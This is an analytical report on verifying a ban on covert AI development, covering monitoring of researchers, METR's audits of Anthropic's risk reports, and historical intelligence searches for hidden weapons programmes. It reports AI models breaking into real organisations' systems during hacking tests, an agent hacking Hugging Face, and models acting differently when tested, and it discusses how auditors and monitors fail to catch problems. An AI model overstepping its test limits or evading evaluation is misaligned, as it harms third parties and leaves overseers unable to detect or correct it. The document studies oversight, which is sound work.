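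The number of people under suspicion could also grow. Scher would like monitors to concentrate on a few hundred researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. As better algorithms let smaller groups do dangerous work, monitors would have reason to watch more people. A screening method that wrongly flags 1% of people would flag five in a group of 500 and 700 in a group of 70,000.

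AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the American government has monitored people with access to secrets. During the Second World War, staff at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory lived on site and couldn't communicate with the outside world. After Edward Snowden leaked documents from the NSA, the agency monitored its staff for unusual behaviour and required two people to approve risky tasks. Both groups had chosen secret work, but a research ban would also affect university scientists who hadn't. A state could also set up such monitoring in the name of the treaty, then use it to find out who was talking to the inspectors.

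Scher responds to doubts about invasive monitoring by arguing that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would accept whatever it took, which he calls "verification at gunpoint". He hopes to limit the harm, but his argument mainly explains why governments would agree to such monitoring, and frightened governments are more likely than calm ones to misuse it.

His proposal to check large training runs for unapproved methods would be less intrusive, because inspectors or their software would read code and leave researchers' private lives alone.

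Plan A relies on openness instead. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Regulators could then read the research without spying on the researchers, and the public could see what values a company was putting into its AI. The hidden project could also read everything the companies published. Plan A accepts this drawback and would have regulators steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy or that work only at large scale.

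In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one participant argued that openness is not enough and called for legal restrictions on teaching and publishing advanced learning algorithms, noting that the United States has long restricted sensitive radar research. Another participant, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that such rules would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety arguments. That is a serious drawback, because outside experts need much of the knowledge used to build an AI system in order to check it.

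Another participant imagined how openness might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that supposedly only makes its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the method also makes the AI more intelligent, and they write to an American regulator. Its 200 staff are busy with complaints that a European model is biased against minorities and that a data centre in the ocean is harming fish. By the time the regulators have talked to each other, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The monitors miss the breakthrough even though nobody hides it very well. The participant doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two through this kind of monitoring.

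### Evidence that could change minds

Many of the numbers in this dispute are guesses, and governments could replace some of them with measurements. A state could hide a known number of chips, or a small team of volunteers doing harmless research, and challenge a friendly intelligence agency to find them. A company could test its auditors with an undeclared training run. The sceptics' case would be weaker if the searchers found most of the planted projects within weeks and rarely accused innocent ones, and stronger if they had found only a quarter after a year.

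Governments could also test how far a small project can get. Scher discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as monitors thought a covert one might have. He has mixed feelings about it. It resembles security teams attacking their own systems to find weaknesses, but if it succeeded too well, it could produce the AI that the treaty was supposed to prevent. A safer version would stop at a fixed level of capability and measure how much each new algorithm helped at different scales. If the improvements shrank on small clusters, the argument from small scale would be much stronger.

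Supporters should worry if a small group matches the leading models with a few thousand chips and no help from anyone else's model, or if agencies keep learning about major advances from press releases. Sceptics should worry less if AI companies automate most of their research and progress speeds up only modestly, because monitors would have longer to notice. The danger of repression would be easier to limit if auditors who saw only code and computing logs could find the planted projects nearly as often as auditors who also read researchers' messages, since governments would have little excuse for reading the messages.

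## How much audits have found so far

The best evidence on auditing so far comes from the few real audits that have been done. Most of the detailed record for 2026 concerns audits of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR repeatedly checked Anthropic's claims about the dangers of its models. It found weak arguments, overconfidence and one important understatement, but it has not announced finding a hidden project.

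### Checking Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

METR (2026) saw some non-public material and concluded in May that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim. The survey was too small and offered too few possible answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had reported otherwise.

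The next report, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. One section covered misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed any severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

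In an October review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Even an AAL-1 audit, the lowest of the four assurance levels, would have let them run their own tests. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

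Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that a higher risk would have shown up. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

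If a model is safe only because its capabilities are limited, someone has to reassess its safety each time it becomes more capable. In its next assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at an increasing rate.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

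The access still had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

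The estimate relies partly on an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's main analysis found that index scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

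*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it by October. A regulator with perfect figures on Anthropic's training compute therefore couldn't have explained most of the change. Watching product launches wouldn't have been enough either. METR could date each model from the day most Anthropic employees got to use it, even if the public never did.

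The internal records were also much more useful than staff opinion. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the idea may not work.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

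Anthropic's reason is plausible, because its rivals would want to know how to do research twice as fast. Unfortunately, the same reason will justify the heaviest redactions at whichever company has automated the most research, which is where outsiders most need to see the evidence.

### What the August report left out

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a second document based on the same access, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic could redact this review too, and METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

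METR's criticism depended on having both versions of the August report, whose wording Brinsa compares. In the published version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

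Anthropic's public sentence was technically consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. This omission is probably METR's most useful finding of 2026. An outsider could have read the public report many times without noticing it, and so could a spy who stole only the final draft of the public version.

The public learned of the difference only when METR published its review, more than two months after the report came out.

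### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that AI companies respond to outside evaluations. Its four researchers collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then searched public documents for responses from companies and governments.

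They counted a finding as adverse if it concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard under AI companies' published safety frameworks. To count, a company's response had to be a specific and proportionate action, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the action publicly and explicitly link it to the finding.

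| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a qualifying company response | 154 (86%) |
| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 |
| Cases of policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 |

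Only 25 of the 179 significant findings led to a qualifying response. The researchers found no public evidence of one for the other 154, but companies may have ignored far fewer. A developer that quietly retrained its model, or added a safeguard without crediting the people who had found the problem, would count as not having responded. It might keep quiet because its lawyers advised it to or because it didn't want to give hackers ideas. A developer might also have had good reason to think a finding was wrong.

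But quiet repairs don't help the public decide whether to trust a company, because the public can't tell whether they happened. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal rules for how companies respond to a finding, how they fix the problem and who checks the repair.

Making audits compulsory isn't enough if the law is badly designed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools,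 so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it.

### Who noticed when AI models broke into real systems

In 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations' computers while testers were measuring the models' hacking skills. A break-in is a better test of monitoring than a disputed estimate, because there is a definite answer to whether it happened.

Anthropic found four of these incidents in its own records. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. One outside partner had built all the tests. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have got online, and disclosed three break-ins on 30 July.

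The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August, while assembling files to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in there. The break-in, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. METR helped uncover it without having read anything, because Anthropic had to work out which transcripts it had before it could share them.

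Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Anthropic ran the search itself, and its own model did most of the reading. An auditor could check a sample of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and some that the first scan did not flag.

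Outside testers discovered another incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. In 9 of 43 attempts, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI, which was well placed to notice because it was running the test, published its report on 4 August.

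X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that during testing in July, one of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that OpenAI officials were "caught unawares". OpenAI's own monitoring evidently hadn't prepared it for the attack. In August the company said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The victim may notice such an attack first, because the intruder leaves traces on the victim's machines. METR investigated the agents' behaviour only after the hack.

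None of these cases began with an auditor reading a company's files and spotting a break-in. But the sample is tiny and includes only break-ins that somebody noticed. Most of the cases also date from before auditors worked permanently inside any of the companies.

### Why auditors miss things

Companies usually choose their auditors and often pay them. METR avoids part of this problem by taking no money from Anthropic, but it still needs access and tokens that only AI companies can give it. METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies have provided both, and an evaluator that offends a company could lose them.

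Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent, doesn't have enough staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence standards for accountants.

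Closer access could make this worse. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko he expects auditors with a badge and a desk to go to staff drinks, make friends with employees and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

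Judging by its public record, METR doesn't look like a captured auditor. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, October and November, and Anthropic allowed the criticism to be published each time. But friendship may affect what auditors suspect before it affects what they write, since it is easier to tell a friend that his survey was too small than to ask whether he is lying.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. It had also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their findings, and that Anthropic wouldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought that the effort to ensure safety had already failed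 once Anthropic reserved any right to redact. The November assessment partly supports both men, since Anthropic allowed an awkward conclusion but removed most of the evidence for it.

METR's access has also varied widely between reviews. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In October it had one document about Anthropic, and in November it had access to records and interviews but not to unreleased models. An auditor needs the records to know which models to ask for, and by trying the models she can check whether the records describe them correctly.

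Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none. She needs people who can tell her where to look. He also thinks an audit team should have an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Two and a half full-time people are far too few for that at a company of Anthropic's size, however good they are.

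Models can also behave differently when they realise that someone is testing them, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk assessment.

### Lessons from fraud and a corroded reactor

Financial auditors have far more experience than AI auditors, and they still miss most fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report covered 1,921 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. External audits uncovered only 3% of them, although more than four-fifths of the victims had external auditors. Tips uncovered 43%, and over half of the tips came from employees.

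This comparison is a little unfair to auditors, whose main job is to check whether a company's accounts are broadly accurate. A clerk can steal a lot of money without making much difference to a large firm's accounts. The figures also leave out fraud that fear of an audit prevented. But AI auditors face a similar problem, because a few engineers can do something dangerous with a tiny share of a company's chips. The ACFE figures suggest that AI auditors should spend less time on documents and more on making it easy for employees to talk to them in private.

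The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a warning against relying too much on inspectors who work on site. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The damage had built up over several years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant.

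The inspectors had seen some of the signs, including acid deposits and filters that kept clogging with rust, but hadn't understood how serious they were. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it regarded the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

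Anthropic also has a good reputation for safety, at least compared with its competitors, so METR's evaluators might give it the benefit of the doubt too. An AI auditor would be even less equipped to spot problems than the inspectors at Davis-Besse, who had decades of experience with reactors and a legal right to be there. Engineers also knew that boric acid corrodes steel, whereas nobody has an equally reliable list of signs that an AI company is losing control of its research.

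### What better auditing would look like

Most of the proposed remedies address these failures. Brundage and colleagues propose a public overseer and outside funding, which would make auditors less dependent on the companies. METR wants Anthropic to survey more staff, offer them more detailed answers and report figures that give earlier warning of progress. The Belfer Center researchers want formal rules for access, companies' responses and follow-up checks. Anthropic is also adding evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which should reduce its dependence on METR's judgement if they look at some of the same evidence.

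Redactions need a separate remedy, because better auditors will usually see more secrets they can't publish. A regulator or a second audit team could receive the unredacted evidence and make its own estimate before seeing the first team's. If METR's estimate for Anthropic was 2 and the other team got 1.9, the public could trust the figure more without seeing the data, while a result of 1.2 would make METR's "about twice as fast" look more like an opinion.

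Anyone could repeat the Belfer count in a couple of years. If the new rules had worked by then, companies would have publicly answered most significant findings, and auditors would have retested the models and confirmed the repairs. Auditors would also have started to find serious problems before companies, victims or journalists did. The fourth Anthropic break-in would have been a good example if METR had found it in February.

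If auditors reported fewer problems, it could mean that companies had become more careful or that auditors had stopped noticing problems. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant looked well run until workers inspected the reactor's lid and found corrosion. Planting an undeclared training run to see whether auditors find it would help distinguish between the two explanations.

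## How often intelligence has found hidden programmes

Intelligence agencies looking for secret weapons programmes have missed large ones for years, found others before they were finished, and helped to start a war over weapons that didn't exist. There is no comparable public record of searches for secret AI projects, so the weapons cases are the best evidence of how such a search might go.

The British *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler, Chilcot and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest account of what an agency believed about Iraq, Iran and Libya at the time. It compares secret reports with what later turned out to be true. It concentrates on the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), in which the heads of the British agencies and other senior officials agree on what the evidence shows.

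### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

In September 1990, just after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) thought Iraq was at least four years from having enough material for one nuclear weapon. It assumed that Iraq was enriching uranium only with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the part that can explode. After the war the JIC learned that Iraq had tried four methods in the 1980s and had got furthest with one that used powerful magnets instead.

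In September 1991 IAEA inspectors found many documents describing a full weapons programme. The JIC now concluded that Iraq could have built its first bomb by 1993 if the war hadn't interrupted the work. Iraq had hidden most of this for years, and it was revealed only because Iraq lost a war and the inspectors had unusual powers. Butler and colleagues say that UN inspections in Iraq between 1991 and 1998 in many ways surpassed anything national agencies could do.

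Even the inspectors missed the crash programme that Iraq began in August 1990 to build a bomb within a year, using nuclear material that the IAEA was supposed to be safeguarding. Iraq admitted this only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected. The JIC had considered this possibility in 1990 and had seen some signs that Saddam might have ordered such a programme, but judged the technical problems "virtually insurmountable" in the time available. That judgement was about right, because Iraq didn't have enough material. The analysts did quite well on this danger, which they had thought of, but badly on the magnets, which they had not considered.

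### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. At about the same time, it began a new programme to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons through genetic engineering (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories disguised as civilian. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand scientists and technicians.

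Western governments began to suspect a Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western agencies learned how big the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

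Even then, the Soviet government kept denying the programme. Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show officials arguing over how much to admit. The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990. That August, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with talking points that included the words "We have no biological weapons". Western experts first visited the laboratories in January 1991 and left more suspicious. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but Russia still keeps the records secret and its military biological institutes closed to outsiders.

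Pasechnik also couldn't reveal what he had never been told. Zilinskas points out that even managers at Biopreparat weren't cleared to know about high-level decisions, including how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. At Vector, a virus laboratory in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared for offensive work, though others must have guessed that it was going on.

This case weakens the assumption that a big secret project will leak. The programme had 3,000 employees, yet the West waited some 17 years for one defector of Pasechnik's importance, or roughly one per 50,000 years of employment. If each employee had had a 1% chance of exposing the programme in any year, about 30 people a year would have done so. Soviet citizens couldn't easily leave the country, and most of the staff had little to tell, so an American AI company would surely leak faster, though a military AI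 project in a closed society might not.

### Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

Agencies and others have found secret nuclear buildings sooner. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors need. Foreign governments may have known earlier, since an agency that had found the sites would have had good reason to keep quiet.

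Iran was interested in enrichment long before it built Natanz. According to a Malaysian police report quoted by Butler and colleagues, a middleman was asked in 1994 or 1995 to ship two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran, and the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash. Finding Natanz didn't reveal the whole programme, and in 2004 the IAEA was still trying to get complete information about Iran's work on a more advanced centrifuge.

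Iran built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. The plant was not yet working when the United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building another plant. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years, but didn't identify their sources.

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001, with help from North Korea. Satellites could photograph the plain building around the reactor but couldn't show what was inside. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the interior, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer, and bombed the site that September, before the reactor had started operating. The photographs left American agencies in little doubt that it was a reactor. But they found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel,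 and had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme.

In the most impressive success that Butler and colleagues describe, the agencies started with a supplier. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had run Pakistan's enrichment work, was selling the technology abroad. Agencies picked up scattered clues in the 1990s, and by early 2000 they realised he was at the centre of an international network. Over the next three years they identified its banks, its shipping companies and a factory in Malaysia. They delayed closing the network down to learn more about its customers. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, and in December Libya gave up its programme.

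Butler and colleagues credit a team of experts who worked on the case for years, agencies that shared even their most sensitive information, and some luck. It also helped that each supplier led to customers and each customer led back to suppliers. The same approach should work against chip smugglers, but it would be much less useful against a group that got its algorithms from a published paper and its chips from an ordinary shop.

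### The weapons that weren't there

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier that said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was making more. After the invasion in March 2003, searchers found no significant stocks. Butler and colleagues thought that Iraq had had few or no chemical or biological weapons ready for use. They also thought that it had been developing missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed and had hoped to resume its other programmes once the pressure eased.

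The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) had relied on five main human sources. One reported well on some subjects, but on the weapons he repeated what people in his circle had told him. Another passed on reports from a new contact, which are now in serious doubt. SIS withdrew the reports of a third. The two who still seem reliable had given a less worrying picture than the others. A foreign intelligence service supplied another source, who described mobile laboratories for making biological agents, and his reports were also seriously flawed.

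Butler and colleagues give several reasons for these failures. Information had passed through too many people, and good agents had answered questions outside their usual subjects. Under pressure to produce more, SIS had trusted untested sources without checking them properly, partly because it had lost experienced officers to budget cuts. Britain's specialists on chemical and biological weapons never saw one of the most influential reports, because SIS considered the source too sensitive.

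The inquiry didn't think Britain had relied too heavily on Iraqi exiles. A US Senate committee, however, blamed faulty information from defectors, a shortage of spies in Iraq and "group failure" among the agencies, according to a summary by BASIC (2004), a security think tank.

The JIC's earlier mistake about Iraq made the new one more likely. Butler and colleagues found that past underestimates had affected the JIC's judgement for longer than past overestimates. Before the 1991 war, the JIC put Iraq's chemical weapons stock at 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes by assuming that the factories had run at full capacity for two years. That was a sensible precaution when soldiers were about to face those weapons. But from May 1991 the JIC's assessments stopped explaining that such figures were worst cases, so any lower figure Iraq declared could look like a lie. Iraq later said it had made 3,859 tonnes over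 the programme's whole history and had used most of it against Iran, but the UN could never fully check this.

A false alarm may have the opposite effect. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he refused Israel's request to bomb Al Kibar because the intelligence agencies had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. After the false alarm over Iraq, an American president could hardly ignore their doubts. Analysts who monitor AI could overcorrect in the same way, and officials who were surprised by DeepSeek's R1 may be too ready to believe the next alarming report about a Chinese laboratory.

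States have also believed false reports about each other's secret projects. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Zilinskas thinks that Soviet military intelligence, which routinely exaggerated American threats, helped supporters of the Soviet programme argue that the Americans had secretly continued theirs. If he is right, false intelligence contributed to the Soviet Union's own illegal programme.

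### How the agencies found out, and how long it took

A human source was clearly decisive in finding only one of these five programmes, the Soviet one. People inside Iran probably supplied what the exiles knew about Natanz, and Kamil's defection led Iraq to admit its crash programme. The Al Kibar photographs may have come from a computer, and nobody has said publicly how the agencies found Fordow. Human sources were also decisive in 2003, when they helped the agencies reach a wrong conclusion.

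Discovery usually took years. The West took about 17 years to learn the scale of the Soviet programme, perhaps a decade to learn about Iraq's magnets, and about six years to establish what Al Kibar was. The three secret buildings were all discovered before they began operating, but mainly because nuclear plants take a long time to build.

It is much harder to say how often agencies succeed overall. According to an analysis at Good Authority, a political science website, British and American estimates of nuclear proliferation were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time. According to the same analysis, people remember a few famous failures and forget the routine successes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, describes the American record as uneven, with agencies overestimating some programmes and underestimating others.

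A score of 90% can also be less impressive than it sounds. If 95 countries in 100 have no secret programme, an analyst who always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time without ever finding one. The useful figure is the share of hidden programmes that agencies discovered in time, but it can't be calculated because nobody knows how many were never found.

Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies of Khan, Libya, Iran and North Korea were bound to look like successes, because they could only discuss programmes that intelligence had helped to expose. A published list of discoveries therefore can't show how many programmes agencies missed. It may also leave out some successes, since an agency may have stopped a project without telling anyone.

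### How an AI project compares

Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because the only bulky things it needs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them. How much harder depends on whether the project is inventing algorithms or training a large model.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI research on a few chips | A large secret AI project |
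|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Reactor or enrichment plant | Laboratories and factories that could be civilian | An office | A data centre |
| Materials | Uranium or plutonium | Germs and the nutrients to grow them | About eight chips | 10,000 chips or more |
| Staff | Usually thousands | Several thousand at Biopreparat, far fewer for a small programme | A handful | Perhaps hundreds, and fewer as AI does more of the work |
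| Time | Years | Months to restart, in the JIC's 1997 view of Iraq | Days or weeks for an experiment | Months to build, then weeks or months to train a model |
| Telltale trace | Radioactive particles | A leak or an outbreak | Almost none | Heat and power use, as at any data centre |

A big project would be fairly conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts of power, and cite a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world could draw more than 10 megawatts. At the same rate, a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,700 H100s. Eight H100s would need about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025.

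*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates the size of the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. It identifies which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced. Researchers could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, so a hidden cluster could hardly be bigger than that. The estimate doesn't rule out a secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the paper treats hiding one as difficult.

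Nuclear work leaves radioactive traces that most other industries don't. Inspectors' samples of such traces raised doubts about North Korea's declaration in 1992. A secret AI training run gives off the same kind of heat as a video service. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could get around customs checks by making its own chips or using older ones.

Biological weapons are therefore the closest match to AI, at least for research. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, just as a cluster that tests a better chatbot can also test a forbidden algorithm. In both cases the most important evidence is in people's heads, notebooks and computers. Butler and colleagues were impressed by the JIC's work on Iraq's nuclear programme but found its chemical and biological assessments weaker, partly because much of the equipment has innocent uses. Analysts who can see the equipment but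 not its purpose tend to assume the purpose they already suspect.

In some ways the comparison understates how hard it is to monitor AI development. The Soviet programme needed an island in the Aral Sea for open-air tests, while an AI developer can test a model in the building where it was trained. A spy can also send an algorithm by email, which is impossible with anthrax. An AI project may be finished before anyone notices it. In 2024 the American company xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. If spies took six years to find an AI project, as they did with Al Kibar, it would be several generations out of date by the time they investigated it.

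On the other hand, Scher points out that researchers do better work if they record their ideas and experiments, so they often leave a paper trail. Inspectors who gain access to a site may find it, as they did in Iraq in 1991. A state that wanted to train a very large model in secret would also have to hide more equipment than a biological weapons laboratory needs.

Intelligence agencies can also miss small groups outside any government. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo began trying to attack people with chemical and biological agents in 1990, and in June 1994 it killed seven people with nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto. Butler and colleagues note that these attacks attracted little attention outside Japan until the sect released the gas in the Tokyo underground in March 1995. If foreign agencies could overlook a group that was already killing people, they could easily overlook a few researchers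 with a rack of chips.

Better tools could change how often intelligence finds hidden programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a race between technologies that help states build weapons secretly and technologies that help others detect them. AI can assist both, for example by improving weapons simulations or by searching satellite images and trade records for anything unusual. Nobody knows which will improve faster, so even a perfect record of past searches would be an uncertain guide to future ones.

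Experience can mislead experts too. During the Second World War, Britain's leading rocket specialist looked at pictures of the German V-2 and said it couldn't be a rocket. He knew about rockets that burn solid fuel, and a solid-fuel rocket of that size was impossible at the time, but the V-2 burned liquid fuel. An analyst who has learned to look for giant training runs could make the same mistake about a new kind of AI that doesn't need one.

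### Illustration: how much an alarm proves

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Here, the updated probability depends on how common hidden projects are, how often the source detects a real one and how often it raises a false alarm. The figures used here are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 suspects, of whom 5% run a hidden project. That makes 50 guilty suspects and 950 innocent ones. A source raises the alarm on 70% of the guilty, or 35, and on 10% of the innocent, or 95. It has now flagged 130 suspects, of whom 35 are guilty, so the probability that a flagged suspect has a hidden project is about 27%:

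(0.05 × 0.70) ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.035 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 0.27

An alarm from this fairly good source is therefore more likely to be false than true, because far more suspects are innocent than guilty. It is still worth following up, because it makes a hidden programme more than five times as likely as before.

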